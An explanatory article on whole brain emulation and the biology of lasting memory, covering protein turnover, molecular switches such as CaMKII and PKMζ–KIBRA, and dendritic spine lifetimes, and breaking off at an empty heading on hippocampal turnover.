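# How long-term memory lasts in the brain, and how detailed a brain emulation must be

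## What is whole brain emulation, and why does it matter how memories last?

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technology for reproducing a particular brain in software. Researchers would scan the brain's structure in detail, build a computer model from the scan and run it. If the model were faithful enough, it would behave essentially like the original, with the same memories, skills and habits. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) set out a technical roadmap after a workshop at Oxford, and *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reviews the progress since then. Most people who work on the problem want a brain they can experiment on freely, to understand it or to test treatments. Others hope for AI systems with the same basic design as the human brain, which might be easier to align with human values.

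Such a model would have to contain the original's memories. Quanta Magazine's *The Molecular Bond That Helps Secure Your Memories* (2025) recounts that Francis Crick asked in 1984 how a memory can persist for decades when the body replaces its molecules within days, weeks or at most months. A scan has to record whatever preserves the memory through that replacement. The answer also affects how much data the scan must collect, because halving the width of the smallest cube in a three-dimensional image multiplies the number of cubes by eight. A memory stored in coarse features would therefore take far less data to capture than one stored in fine features.

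### Neurons, synapses and memory traces

The human brain has about 86 billion neurons, the cells that carry its electrical signals, and more than 100 trillion connections between them. A neuron collects input on branching fibres called dendrites and sends output along another fibre, the axon, as brief electrical pulses or "spikes". At the end of the axon, the signal crosses a synapse, the junction with the next neuron. At most synapses, the spike causes small packets on the sending side to release a chemical messenger, which drifts across a narrow gap and binds to receptor proteins on the receiving side. The receptors let charge into the receiving neuron or, at inhibitory synapses, hold that neuron back from firing. Synaptic strength is the size of the voltage change that a given incoming signal produces in the receiving neuron.

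Most excitatory synapses in mammals sit on dendritic spines, small protrusions with a rounded head and a thin neck. The postsynaptic density lies inside the head, facing the synaptic gap. It is a dense cluster of receptors and their supporting proteins that appears as a dark patch in electron microscope images. Nearly every spine has one. *Effects of sleep and waking on the synaptic ultrastructure* cites a complete reconstruction of 144 spines from mouse cortex in which only 3.6% lacked it. A map of spines is therefore close to a map of excitatory synapses.

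Synapses change with use. In 1949 the psychologist Donald Hebb proposed that when one neuron helps to make another fire, the connection between them grows stronger, and that memories form this way. In 1973 Tim Bliss and Terje Lømo described a similar effect in anaesthetised rabbits. Bursts of stimulation to a pathway in the hippocampus, a region essential for forming new memories of events, left the pathway's synapses stronger long afterwards. This is called long-term potentiation, or LTP. Its counterpart, long-term depression, weakens synapses. LTP can last at least a year in rats, according to *Long-term potentiation* (Abraham, Bliss and colleagues, 2024). That makes it a good candidate for a memory mechanism, though the evidence is patchier than the textbook account suggests. *Contributions of site- and sex-specific LTPs to everyday memory* points out that many experiments use stimulation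 patterns that do not occur in learning, and that most never establish whether the strengthening lasts.

The engram of a memory is the lasting physical change that stores it. The German zoologist Richard Semon coined the term more than a century ago, and for most of the time since then the engram was only theoretical. Researchers can now tag the neurons that are active while a mouse learns something, make those neurons sensitive to light, and later switch them on with a flash. The mouse then behaves as though it remembers. These experiments locate cells that take part in a memory, but they don't show which property of the cells or their synapses holds the information.

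Poo, Pignatelli and colleagues (2016), in *What is memory?*, described "a clear consensus" that engrams lie in specific assemblies of synapses. To find out whether that consensus exists, Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, surveyed 312 neuroscientists. Of those who answered the question, 70.5% agreed that long-term memory consists mainly of lasting changes in connectivity and synaptic strength, rather than in molecular or subcellular details. That is a solid majority but not a consensus. The result may not represent the field exactly, because only roughly one in eight of the invited memory specialists responded, and a smaller share of the other neuroscientists did.

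If the majority is right, the natural thing to scan is the connectome, the map of which neurons connect to which. To make one, researchers preserve a dead brain chemically, cut it into slices often only tens of nanometres thick (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre) and photograph each slice, usually with an electron microscope. Software then traces the neurons from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The images show shapes and contacts very well but little about which receptors, ion channels or messengers are present, so many researchers want to annotate the map with molecular data.

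### Emulation and simulation

In computing, an emulator is software that reproduces the workings of another machine closely enough to run that machine's programs. Sandberg and Bostrom apply the term to brains and contrast it with simulation. An emulation matches the internal causes of a system's outward results, at some suitable level of description, while a simulation matches only the results.

They also give a formal version. Suppose the brain has a state x that changes step by step under a rule f, so that x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), where I is the input. The brain's output is O(t) = g(x(t)). A computer model has its own state X, a rule F for updating it, and a function G that turns states into output. The model simulates the brain if, starting from nearly the same state and receiving the same input, it gives the same output within a tolerance. To count as an emulation, it must also satisfy F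 = f, apart from a one-to-one relabelling of states. This extra condition excludes a model whose internal dynamics are wrong but whose G is contrived to give the right output.

Taken strictly, the definition is too demanding, because even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so tiny initial differences grow until the copy diverges from the original. But brains work despite being noisy, so Sandberg and Bostrom suggest a softer standard that only requires the model's errors to be smaller than the brain's own noise. The emulation would then follow a course the original might have taken, though not necessarily the one it did.

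Zanichelli and colleagues adopt the same distinction and illustrate it with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could learn to imitate the author's style and opinions convincingly. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would most likely make up a plausible answer. An emulation of the author's brain would find the actual trace of the memory, or report that there was none. More training on the same diary would not fix this, because the diary holds far less information than the author's brain, and many different brains could have produced the same text.

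The diary example also shows why memory matters for this technology. Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish an emulation that shows the full range of behaviour typical of a species from one that reproduces an individual, which must keep most of that individual's memories and skills. A generic human emulation could be built largely from facts about how human neurons work, gathered from many brains, but emulating a particular person also requires that person's own engrams.

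Zanichelli and colleagues call a model "whole brain" if it includes at least 90% of the neurons in the target brain. They also set minimum criteria for an emulation and treat accuracy as a separate measurement, so a model can qualify as an emulation and still be inaccurate. Max Schons, a co-author of their report, gives a shorter list of requirements in *Building Brains on a Computer*. He argues that a viable emulation needs a wiring diagram, some non-neuronal cells and modulating systems such as hormones, accurate neural activity, and wiring that changes with experience. He found no existing model that had them all.

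### Scale separation

Neither definition of emulation specifies how detailed the model must be. Zanichelli and colleagues refer to "a chosen level of biophysical detail" without saying which level, and Sandberg and Bostrom refer to "all relevant properties" without saying which properties are relevant. A model of every particle in the brain would plausibly be enough, but nobody could build one, so the hope is that a much coarser model will be enough.

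That hope depends on scale separation, which means that behaviour at one level can be predicted without tracking the details below it. For example, physicists can predict how the modes of a laser's light grow and decay without following each atom. Computers also have scale separation. The Carboncopies Foundation's *Updating the Roadmap to Whole Brain Emulation Part 5* (2020) gives the example of a Nintendo emulator, which has to get the console's bitwise operations right but can ignore the quality of the silicon in its chips. In turbulent fluids, which lack scale separation, small eddies feed into large ones, so a model has to include the small scale to predict the large one.

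Whether the brain resembles the computer or the turbulent fluid is an empirical question. Sandberg and Bostrom think a break might occur at the synapse, where a simple description of how strength changes could replace the underlying chemistry. It might also occur lower, between individual molecules and their concentrations, or less probably higher, at the level of small columns of neurons in the cortex. Stimulating a single neuron can influence an animal's decision about what it senses, which counts against the higher option because small disturbances can evidently grow from at least the scale of one cell. If they grow from every scale, down to the smallest, whole brain emulation is infeasible on Sandberg and Bostrom's account.

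Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues use a narrower term, "critical scale", for the level of detail at which the brain stores memories. The exact positions of cholesterol molecules in a neuron's membrane are presumably below this scale, and the total volume of the hippocampus is above it. Their respondents disagreed about where it lies between the two. The critical scale could also differ from the scale needed to run an emulation. For example, synaptic strengths might store everything a person remembers, while neurons' responses to those strengths depend on ion channels unrelated to any particular memory.

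### Three meanings of "resolution"

Discussions of how detailed an emulation must be often confuse three quantities, which are distinct even for a single synapse. Scan resolution is the size of the smallest structure the imaging can distinguish. State precision is how exactly a quantity such as synaptic strength must be known. Model detail is how much biological mechanism the running emulation includes.

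If the synapse sits on a spine in the hippocampus, the spine's neck can be 50 nanometres across or less. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that imaging needs a resolution of around 5 nanometres to show such structures. A much blurrier scan might still show the spine's head but miss the neck, which shows which dendrite the spine belongs to. This failure of scan resolution would put an error into the wiring diagram.

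An emulation needs a number for each synapse's strength, which must be estimated from the shape that a sharp scan shows. Size is a fair guide to strength. *Geometry and the Organizational Principle of Spine Synapses along a Dendrite* reports that the volume of the spine head correlates with the area of the postsynaptic density at 0.80 and 0.89 in two layers of the hippocampus, where 1 is a perfect match in rank, but at only 0.42 in the cerebellum. The area correlates with the number of receptors, and a long neck weakens the signal on its way to the cell body. Each step from shape to strength adds some error, and a sharper image removes only part of it. Researchers can also improve precision without changing the images. *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity* did this by measuring each spine's volume several times and averaging the results.

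*On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons* (Cook, 2026) cites an estimate that synaptic strength has a range of about 5 bits, enough for 32 distinguishable levels. Storing that for roughly 10¹⁴ synapses would take some 50 terabytes, a modest amount for a human brain. Noise also limits how much precision is useful. Each extra bit used to store a signal lowers the rounding error by about 6 decibels, but once that error is well below the synapse's natural noise, more bits add no real information. A scan may therefore need extremely detailed images but only a rough value for each synapse's strength.

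An emulation can model a synapse's strength in more or less detail. In the simplest model, the strength is a fixed weight that multiplies every incoming signal. Many real synapses also weaken or strengthen temporarily under repeated use, and Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that including this takes one to three extra variables per synapse. These variables are part of the forward dynamics, which describe how neurons respond over milliseconds to seconds given their present state. To form new long-term memories, the emulation would also need update rules, such as a rule for LTP, which change the strengths over minutes to weeks. An emulation with perfect weights but no update rules might recall its childhood but be unable to form lasting memories of new conversations.

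The biology behind a detailed model need not come from the scanned brain. In MIRI's *Randal A. Koene on Whole Brain Emulation* (2014), an interview published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the neuroscientist Randal Koene thought it unlikely that anyone would have to map every protein throughout a brain. He expected researchers to study representative pieces that thoroughly instead, and to learn from them how measurable quantities translate into a model's parameters. Rules that all synapses of one type share can be worked out once, in other brains. The strength of this synapse in this person cannot. There is no agreement yet on how much of either is enough, as Jeffrey Brown, who works on connectomes at MIT, says in the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*

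### The argument from stability

The turnover of the brain's material seems to offer a shortcut to the answer. If a memory outlives some part of the brain, perhaps an emulation can leave that part out. Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. Some memories last for decades.
2. The brain replaces or rearranges a given component much sooner.
3. So the memory cannot consist in those particular components.
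4. So an emulation need not copy them.

Few people would dispute the first premise. The second is well supported for most proteins, nearly all of which are replaced within months, according to Cook. It is more contested for synapses. Cook cites evidence that most spines in the hippocampus are replaced every two weeks, but spines in other regions may last much longer. According to The Transmitter, some neuroscientists think that changes at specific synapses last as long as the memory does, while others deny that a memory is stored in any fixed set of synapses.

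Step 3 follows if it is about individual objects. A protein molecule that a cell broke down in March cannot hold a memory in December. But proteins of that kind could still matter, because an old molecule might pass its chemical state on to its replacement. Cook compares this to the ship of Theseus, which persisted although its crew replaced every timber.

The last step is the doubtful one. Taken literally, it is trivial, because software contains none of the original's molecules. It saves work only if "need not copy" means that the scan need not record the state those components are in, and turnover alone does not show that. If molecules pass their states to their replacements, the pattern of states at any given moment may be the memory, even though no molecule in it is more than a few months old. A scan that ignored the pattern would then lose the memory, unless something easier to see,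 such as the size of the spine, carried the same information. The same problem applies to how precisely states must be measured. Even if a synapse's strength varies by a fifth from week to week, a scan may need to measure it more finely than that, because other synapses could be shifting to compensate, and the memory would then depend on the combination of values. To establish step 4, researchers would have to show that a memory survives when the detail itself is lost and nothing remains that could restore it.

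## How can a memory outlast the molecules of the synapse?

The argument from stability depends on how fast the brain replaces its proteins. To measure this, biologists feed an animal an amino acid (a building block of proteins) that contains a heavier but harmless form of carbon. Proteins the animal makes after the diet change weigh slightly more than copies of the same proteins made earlier. Biologists then use a mass spectrometer, which sorts molecules by mass, to measure what share of each protein is new.

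Fornasiero, Mandad and colleagues (2018), in *Precisely measured protein lifetimes in the mouse brain reveal differences across tissues*, gave mice food containing heavy lysine for 5, 14 or 21 days, and for up to 60 days to catch the slowest proteins. The main difficulty was that mice also build proteins from lysine recycled from older ones, and at first that lysine is light. Protein made from it is new but looks old, so ignoring recycling would overstate how long proteins last. The team estimated that about half the lysine in new brain proteins came directly from food, and corrected for the rest. As a check, they triggered production of a foreign protein in the mice. All of that protein was new, and its share of heavy lysine agreed well with the estimate.

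Protein half-lives in the cortex ranged from about one day to several hundred, with most between 3 and 13 days. (A half-life is the time in which half of the original molecules disappear. Fornasiero and colleagues call these half-lives "lifetimes".) The receptors that carry most of the fast excitatory current at synapses had half-lives of 9 to 10 days. Neurexins and neuroligins, which help hold the two sides of a synapse together, had half-lives of about 10 days, and another adhesion protein, NCAM-1, had one of about 20. Only about 2% of proteins had half-lives over 33 days. These included histones, which package DNA, and parts of the matrix between cells, which forms long-lived nets around some neurons. Proteins turn over faster in cell culture. *Local and global influences on protein turnover in neurons and glia* (Dörrbaum, Kochen and colleagues, 2018) reports a median half-life of 5.4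 days in cultured rat hippocampal cells.

One synaptic protein shows what such rates mean for a memory. PSD95 is a scaffold in the postsynaptic density that helps to hold receptors in place, and mice and humans with mutations in it have severe learning problems. Morris, Bulovaite and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential replacement of PSD95 subunits in postsynaptic supercomplexes*, found that the mouse forebrain replaces about 40% of its PSD95 in 7 days. If every molecule runs the same risk of breakdown each day, 60% of the original molecules remain after one week, 36% after two, and so on:

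half-life = 7 × ln 2 / ln(1/0.6) ≈ 9.5 days

share left after a year = 0.6^(365/7) ≈ 3 × 10⁻¹²

Three original molecules in a trillion would remain after a year, so a typical synapse would have none.

Another method supports the estimate. Mohar, Michel and colleagues (2025), in *DELTA*, labelled all the PSD95 in living mice with one dye and the PSD95 made during the next two weeks with another. The protein's mean lifetime ranged from 10.9 to 17.8 days across brain regions. Mean lifetime is about 1.44 times the half-life when decay is exponential, so the 40% figure implies a mean of 13.7 days, well inside the range. Experience also changes the rate of turnover. In mice that spent two weeks in a more stimulating cage, the mean lifetime fell from 14.2 days to 11.8.

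The lifetime of PSD95 also varies between synapses, from a few hours to several months in earlier measurements that Morris and colleagues cite. *Protein trafficking and synaptic demand configure complex and dynamic synaptome architectures* (2026) reports that it even varies within a single cell, tending to rise with distance from the cell body in one type of hippocampal neuron. The limits of the hours-to-months range are uncertain because the earlier work used a single dye. Mohar and colleagues found that the single-dye method gave 8.1 days for the neocortex, while their own method gave 15.2 days and measurement with a heavy-lysine diet gave 15.9.

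Morris and colleagues raise the possibility that in mice, which forget most things within days or weeks, the slowest synapses could keep their proteins for as long as a memory lasts. This cannot explain a human memory of childhood. With a half-life of three months, 6% of the molecules would remain after a year, but fewer than one in a trillion after ten years.

### How new molecules can take on the state of old ones

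Crick proposed in 1984 that a synapse could replace its molecules one at a time without changing its overall state. Suppose that learning adds a chemical mark to both proteins in a pair. Later the cell breaks one down and replaces it with an unmarked copy. If the remaining protein can mark the new one, both are marked again before the cell replaces the second original. Eventually the pair contains neither original but still carries both marks. A pair that began without marks stays unmarked, because neither protein can mark the other.

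John Lisman independently reached a similar idea in 1985 and specified the chemistry, with a phosphate group as the mark. Enzymes called kinases attach phosphate groups to proteins, and phosphatases remove them. Lisman proposed a kinase that becomes active when it carries a phosphate and can then attach phosphates to other copies of itself (recounted in Rudy 2026, *Oligomer logic of memory molecules*). In a synapse with many active copies, these would soon activate any new copies, but in a synapse with few, the phosphatase would reverse any stray activation.

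A simple equation shows how this could store a memory. Let A be the amount of active kinase in a synapse, and measure time in units of an active molecule's mean lifetime:

dA/dt = 2.5A²/(1 + A²) − A

The first term is the gain in active kinase, as active molecules activate new ones. The last term is the loss, by breakdown or by removal of the phosphate. A is squared because active molecules must work together to activate others, so a small number has little effect. The denominator limits the gain to 2.5 however large A becomes, because the supply of new molecules is limited.

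| Active kinase, A | Gain | Loss | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.34 | 0.40 | −0.06 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.25 | 1.00 | +0.25 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0 |
| 3 | 2.25 | 3.00 | −0.75 |

Gain and loss of active kinase (A) balance when A is 0, 0.5 or 2. The values 0 and 2 are stable, because the synapse returns to them after a small disturbance. The value 0.5 is a threshold, below which A falls to 0 and above which it settles at 2. A burst of activity that pushes A past this threshold therefore switches the synapse on, and it stays on after the burst ends.

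At A = 2, the synapse loses and replaces as much active kinase in each unit of time as it contains. After a hundred units, almost none of the original molecules remain, but A is still 2. If the synapse suddenly lost a quarter of its active kinase, A would drop to 1.5 and then recover. If it lost four-fifths, A would drop to 0.4, which is below the threshold, and the memory would be lost.

The square is essential because with a gain of 2.5A/(1 + A), the equation balances only at 0 and 1.5, and 0 is no longer stable. A single stray activation would then grow until the synapse switched on. Every synapse would eventually end up in the same state, and the difference between them, which is the memory, would disappear.

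### Why small numbers of molecules cause accidental switching

The equation treats A as a smooth quantity, but a synapse contains a countable number of molecules, and each one breaks down at a random moment. By chance, several may disappear before the synapse can replace them. If the threshold is a quarter of the number of active molecules in the "on" state, a synapse with 4 reaches it when 3 are missing at once, while a synapse with 40 reaches it only when 30 are. If each molecule independently has a one in ten chance of being missing at a given moment, the chance that at least 3 of 4 are missing is about 1 in 270, and the chance that at least 30 of 40 are missing is about 3 in 10²².

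Miller, Zhabotinsky and colleagues (2005), in *The Stability of a Stochastic CaMKII Switch*, studied this problem in a detailed simulation of CaMKII, the kinase Lisman favoured. Calcium that enters a synapse during strong activity activates this enzyme, which LTP needs to start. Twelve CaMKII subunits form a complex called a holoenzyme, with two rings of six. A subunit that has gained a phosphate stays active after the calcium has gone, and helps its neighbour in the ring gain one too.

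In the simulation, a ring with no phosphates takes about 3.5 hours to gain its first at resting calcium levels, but its other subunits then gain theirs at intervals of minutes. The phosphatase removes each phosphate within about 5 minutes when few subunits carry one, but takes almost an hour when most do, because it has too many targets. A new holoenzyme without phosphates therefore tends to take on the state of those around it. The simulation replaced each holoenzyme after 30 hours on average, a figure taken from experiments.

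A switch of 4 holoenzymes lasted for days to weeks before it flipped by accident, and a switch of 16 could last a human lifetime. Each of the 12 extra holoenzymes nearly doubled the duration, and 12 doublings would turn one week into nearly 80 years. A typical postsynaptic density contains about 30 holoenzymes, so a lifelong switch is possible in principle.

Protein turnover caused the failures. Just before one switch of 16 holoenzymes turned off, it lost six of them within three hours instead of the usual one or two. Turnover can therefore erase even a molecular memory that is built to survive it.

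The long durations also depended on favourable parameter values. Miller and colleagues chose the less certain values so that both states would be stable, and they had to keep kinase and phosphatase in balance. When they let the number of holoenzymes drift between 14 and 18, and the amount of phosphatase vary slowly by half in either direction, both states lasted less than ten years. They concluded that a synapse must replace a lost holoenzyme within minutes rather than hours. Average calcium also had to stay within several percent of its proper level. Synapses might meet these requirements, but the simulation shows only that a lifelong CaMKII switch could exist, not that synapses contain one.

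Other molecules could form a switch too. Hayer and Bhalla (2005), in *Molecular Switches at the Synapse Emerge from Receptor and Kinase Traffic*, simulated AMPA receptors, which carry most of the fast excitatory current, as they move in and out of the synapse. Once enough receptors with phosphates had gathered in the membrane, they overloaded the phosphatase that would otherwise have sent them back inside, so the receptors helped to keep each other in place. The "on" state lasted only about 42 hours with the standard settings, but more than two months with roughly twice as many anchoring sites. Hayer and Bhalla suggested that larger spines, which would have more anchors, should hold their state for longer.

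### Testing replacement and the transfer of state

For Crick's proposal to be right, a synapse must replace the molecules in a complex one by one, and the new molecules must take on the state of the old ones. Experiments can test these two claims separately.

Morris and colleagues tested the first claim with PSD95, which sits inside large assemblies of proteins. They used mice whose PSD95 carries a tag that binds permanently to certain dyes. They injected one dye into the tail vein to label the existing PSD95. Six hours or seven days later, they extracted the assemblies from the brain and added a second dye, which labelled only copies made since the injection. An assembly that had replaced some but not all of its old PSD95 would show both colours under the microscope.

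At the start, 96% of the assemblies carried only the first dye. After a week, 56% still did, 32% carried only the second, and 12% carried both. In material from synapses alone, 27% carried both. Some assemblies had clearly exchanged one copy of PSD95 and kept another, as Crick's scheme requires. But one-by-one exchange probably doesn't explain all of the replacement. If every assembly held two copies and the brain replaced 40% of the copies independently, 48% of the assemblies would be mixed, more than either measured share. Many assemblies may hold only one copy, and the brain may replace others whole.

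The mixed share was highest in the cortex, at 19%, and lowest in the olfactory bulb, at 4%. It was closely and positively correlated with the half-life of PSD95 across the five regions tested. Morris and colleagues suggest that slow replacement makes cortical synapses suitable for long-term memory. Their experiment did not test Crick's second claim, because it tracked the age of each molecule and not any mark that an old copy might pass to a new one.

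Lee, Chen and Nicoll (2022), in *Synaptic memory survives molecular turnover*, tested that second claim with CaMKII. They cultured slices of rat hippocampus and added two drugs that stop calcium from entering neurons through its usual channels, so that new calcium signals would not reactivate the enzyme. They then applied a CaMKII inhibitor and measured the drop in current to find out how much synaptic transmission depended on the active enzyme. The inhibitor cut transmission by roughly half. The drop was the same after 2 to 3 days in culture (7 cells), 7 days (5 cells) and 14 days (7 cells).

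CaMKII has a half-life of 2 to 4 days, so between 1% and 9% of the original molecules should remain after two weeks. In the same laboratory's earlier experiments, the protein became undetectable within two weeks after its gene was deleted. The few remaining molecules could hardly account for activity that had not fallen at all.

In the undisturbed cells, the new CaMKII molecules most likely got their activity from the old ones, rather than becoming active by themselves with the help of calcium released inside the cells. The team tested this by giving some neurons a different inhibitor, which blocks CaMKII only while blue light shines on it and for less than a minute afterwards. They switched the enzyme off with light and then left the slices alone. The treated cells carried 30% less current than untreated neighbours one day later (14 pairs) and 51% less after two weeks (12 pairs), so CaMKII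 did not become active again after it had been switched off.

This is the most direct evidence that a synaptic state can pass from one generation of molecules to the next, but the slices came from rats about a week old, the experiment lasted two weeks, and nobody tested a memory. Lee and colleagues think the activity was left over from LTP in the living animal, but they did not induce the LTP themselves. They also could not tell whether holoenzymes swap subunits or activate one another while intact. A simulation in *Subunit exchange enhances information retention by CaMKII in dendritic spines* (2018) supports the idea that swapping subunits would help the enzyme keep its state.

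Whether CaMKII maintains memories in living animals is a separate and contested question. Rudy says that the proposal "did not hold up". Researchers who favour a different kinase, PKMζ, say CaMKII helps to form memories but not to maintain them. Lee and colleagues reply that CaMKII supports about half of synaptic transmission in their slices, and they cite evidence that LTP depends on it for at least the first hour, though memories can last a lifetime. The proposed mechanism is also incomplete. CaMKII seems to strengthen a synapse only while attached to a receptor that the cell replaces within two weeks, and nobody knows how the active enzyme would move to the next receptor.

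### PKMζ and KIBRA

The kinase PKMζ lacks the part that switches related kinases off, so it is always active. Its effect at a synapse depends mainly on how much of it is there. The neuroscientist Todd Sacktor found in the early 1990s that the level of PKMζ rose when synapses in hippocampal slices strengthened. In 2006 Sacktor and André Fenton reported that blocking PKMζ erased rats' memories, even month-old ones. Other laboratories found the same for different kinds of memory, such as fear and taste.

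In 2013 two independent groups bred mice without PKMζ, and the mice could still form memories. The molecule therefore could not be indispensable, and the drug that erased memories in normal animals may have worked by blocking something else. Sacktor and Fenton replied in 2016 that a related kinase, PKCι/λ, takes over when PKMζ is missing from birth.

That reply can be tested, which matters because it could otherwise look like a way of protecting the theory from any evidence. If it is right, a drug that acts only through PKMζ should erase memories in normal mice and leave them intact in mice that rely on the substitute. Hsieh, Cano and colleagues (2026) report in *PKMζ-KIBRA interactions, molecular turnover, and memory* that a newer drug called ζ-stat has this pattern of effects. This is the best answer so far to the 2013 results in mice, and it also means that more than one kind of molecule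 can maintain a memory.

PKMζ also breaks down within days, so it still needs some way to survive turnover. In 2024 a team led by Panayiotis Tsokas, with Sacktor and Fenton, proposed that it does so by binding to KIBRA, a scaffold protein found at synapses. Using a method that makes the two proteins glow when they come together, the team found that many pairs formed and persisted after stimulation that produced LTP. A drug that separated the pairs weakened the synapses and removed memories up to four weeks old. Quanta Magazine reports that the memories did not return after the drug wore off, although the mice could learn again. KIBRA could also guide PKMζ to the right synapses by tagging those that were active during learning.

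Binding to KIBRA protects PKMζ from breakdown. But in a mathematical model that Harel Shouval, Sacktor and colleagues published in 2025, the two proteins in a pair eventually separate and quickly break down, and the information is lost. Larger groups can last. If three pairs join into a hexamer, a group of six proteins, and one protein is lost, the other five hold its place until a new copy arrives. As in the two-state equation, this works only if the molecules cooperate. But active CaMKII speeds up the gain of new active molecules, whereas binding to KIBRA slows the loss of existing ones.

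Hsieh and colleagues looked for such hexamers with AlphaFold 3, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins and how they fit together. In the predicted pair, the part of PKMζ that ζ-stat binds does not touch KIBRA, but in the predicted hexamer that part links one pair to the next. If the prediction is right, ζ-stat should leave pairs intact but stop larger groups from forming.

They then tested the drug on an old memory. Mice learned to avoid one sector of a slowly rotating arena, where they received a mild shock. Four weeks later, the team injected either ζ-stat or a drug-free solution into the hippocampus on both sides of the brain. Two days after that, when the drug had gone, they put the mice back in the arena with the shock turned off. The mice given the drug-free solution still avoided the sector, but those given ζ-stat did not. Each group had five mice, and the difference was statistically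 significant (P = 0.008).

The result shows that the drug disrupts a month-old memory, but it is weaker evidence for hexamers. Nobody observed a hexamer in these mice, and a drug that only split the pairs should also have erased the memory, as an earlier one did. The argument for hexamers therefore depends on the AlphaFold structure being correct. A predicted structure and ten mice are not enough to support Rudy's claim that Crick's solution "has been achieved".

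A second AlphaFold study, *Generating models for isoform-specific PKM-KIBRA interactions with BIFC, stabilization and AlphaFold 3* (Amoah, Dunn and colleagues, 2026), examined related proteins in neurons from the sea slug *Aplysia*. Two variants of KIBRA attached to the slug's version of the kinase without protecting it from breakdown, so binding alone does not always protect it. The predicted structures suggest that KIBRA protects the kinase when holding it in an inhibited state. If the same is true in mammals, the complex would preserve PKMζ but keep it from working while bound, and the theory would have to explain how it becomes active again. Nobody has yet confirmed these structures by experiment either.

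The evidence that KIBRA matters for memory in some way is broader. *From Synapses to Circuits, the Role of KIBRA and the WWC Family* (Volk, 2026) reviews studies in which removing KIBRA from mice or reducing it in adult rats impaired memory. Memory also suffered when adult mice made about 2.5 times the normal amount, so the level apparently has to stay within limits. In an analysis of 8,909 people, a common variant of the KIBRA gene accounted for only 0.5% of the differences in memory for events. None of these findings shows that the bond with PKMζ is responsible, because KIBRA binds many other proteins. More specific support comes from *KIBRA repairs synaptic plasticity and promotes resilience to tauopathy-related memory loss* (2024), in which a fragment of KIBRA raised the level of PKMζ in the spines of cultured neurons.

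If PKMζ maintains memories, its level should stay high for as long as they last. Han, Grau-Perales and colleagues (2026), in *Persistently Increased Expression of PKMzeta and Unbiased Gene Expression Profiles*, tested this in the same kind of arena. They permanently labelled the neurons that were active as mice recalled which sector to avoid. Thirty days later, the labelled cells of four trained mice contained more PKMζ than those of four untrained mice, at several stages of the main pathway through the hippocampus. The activity of the PKMζ gene had not risen correspondingly, so the cells must have either made more protein from the same genetic messages or broken it down more slowly. The KIBRA theory predicts slower breakdown, but the experiment could not distinguish the two, and it measured layers of tissue rather than single synapses.

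A drug that reliably seems to erase a memory may not have destroyed it. David Glanzman, a neurobiologist at UCLA, once thought that blocking a kinase similar to PKMζ had erased memories in sea slugs, but he later revived them. He accepts that PKMζ helps to maintain strong synapses but doubts that the memory itself is stored there. In the mouse experiments, the memories did not return once the drug was gone, but the tests described here did not include deliberate attempts to revive them.

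### What is preserved

In both the CaMKII and the PKMζ accounts, the amount of active kinase in a particular synapse is what lasts. This amount does not have to stay exactly fixed, because the synapse corrects small deviations. A scan for an emulation would need to capture the amount or something that reliably indicates it.

A single switch preserves very little information about that amount. In the two-state equation, a synapse that starts at 1.7 and one that starts at 2.4 both settle at 2, so the difference between them is lost. But Bartol and colleagues (2015) measured spine sizes in the hippocampus and found about 26 distinguishable levels of synaptic strength, or 4.7 bits. Encoding 26 levels would take at least five on-off switches with different effects on strength, because four give only 16 combinations. Miller and colleagues found that a switch needs about 15 CaMKII holoenzymes to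 last a human lifetime, so five switches would need about 75, but a typical synapse has only about 30. CaMKII switches of this kind could therefore mark a synapse as strong or weak for decades, but they could not preserve 26 levels of strength.

Finer differences might last in another way. Hayer and Bhalla found that a receptor switch and a CaMKII switch in the same synapse could work fairly independently, giving the synapse more than two stable states. Alternatively, the size of the synapse might set its exact strength while the kinases keep it from shrinking. Or the finer differences may not last, and long-term memory may depend on a coarser distinction spread over many synapses. How precisely a scan would need to measure the state of each synapse depends on which of these is correct.

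They would also affect whether a scan needs molecular annotation. PKMζ strengthens a synapse by keeping more AMPA receptors in it, and the number of receptors rises with the area of the postsynaptic density, which an electron microscope can measure. It might therefore be possible to infer the amount of kinase from structure alone. A useful test would be to erase a memory with ζ-stat and then measure the synapses. If they had shrunk, structure would be a good guide to the stored state, but if they looked the same, a purely structural scan would miss something essential. Hsieh and colleagues tested behaviour but did not measure synapses.

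All of these mechanisms also depend on the synapse itself surviving. When a neuron withdraws a spine, the switch inside it is lost too, even if that switch could outlast its individual molecules.

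## Do synapses last as long as the memories they are thought to hold?

To find out how long synapses last, researchers photograph dendritic spines in living mice over weeks or months. They use mice in which a few neurons make a fluorescent protein, so that single dendrites stand out, and fit a glass window over the brain. Every few days, they photograph the same stretch of dendrite with a two-photon microscope, which can focus below the surface of living tissue. They count a spine as the same one if it is still in the same place relative to its neighbours.

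Counting spines overestimates how fast synapses disappear because most short-lived spines fail to form a synapse, according to *Spatiotemporal dynamics of dendritic spines in the living brain*. The error is probably small, at least in the cortex, because nearly all spines there have a postsynaptic density.

### Long-lived spines in the cortex

Many spines in the cortex last for months. *Actin Cytoskeleton Role in the Maintenance of Neuronal Morphology and Long-Term Memory* (Lamprecht, 2021) reviews experiments that found such spines in the visual and auditory cortex of mice. *Lamina-specific AMPA receptor dynamics following visual deprivation in vivo* reports that 68% of spines in the visual cortex of awake mice persisted through 10 days of imaging. According to Stanford News' *Brain connections last as long as the memories they store*, earlier work found that about half of cortical spines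 seem permanent and the rest turn over every 5 to 15 days.

"Permanent" means only that the experiment was too short to detect any loss. One influential data set covers 28 days, too short a time for anyone to notice if its long-lasting spines were disappearing at 1% a month. At that rate, only 30% of them would remain after ten years and about 0.2% after fifty. The mouse data therefore show that many cortical synapses could hold a memory for a large part of a mouse's life, but they cannot show that human synapses last for decades.

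### Faster turnover in the hippocampus

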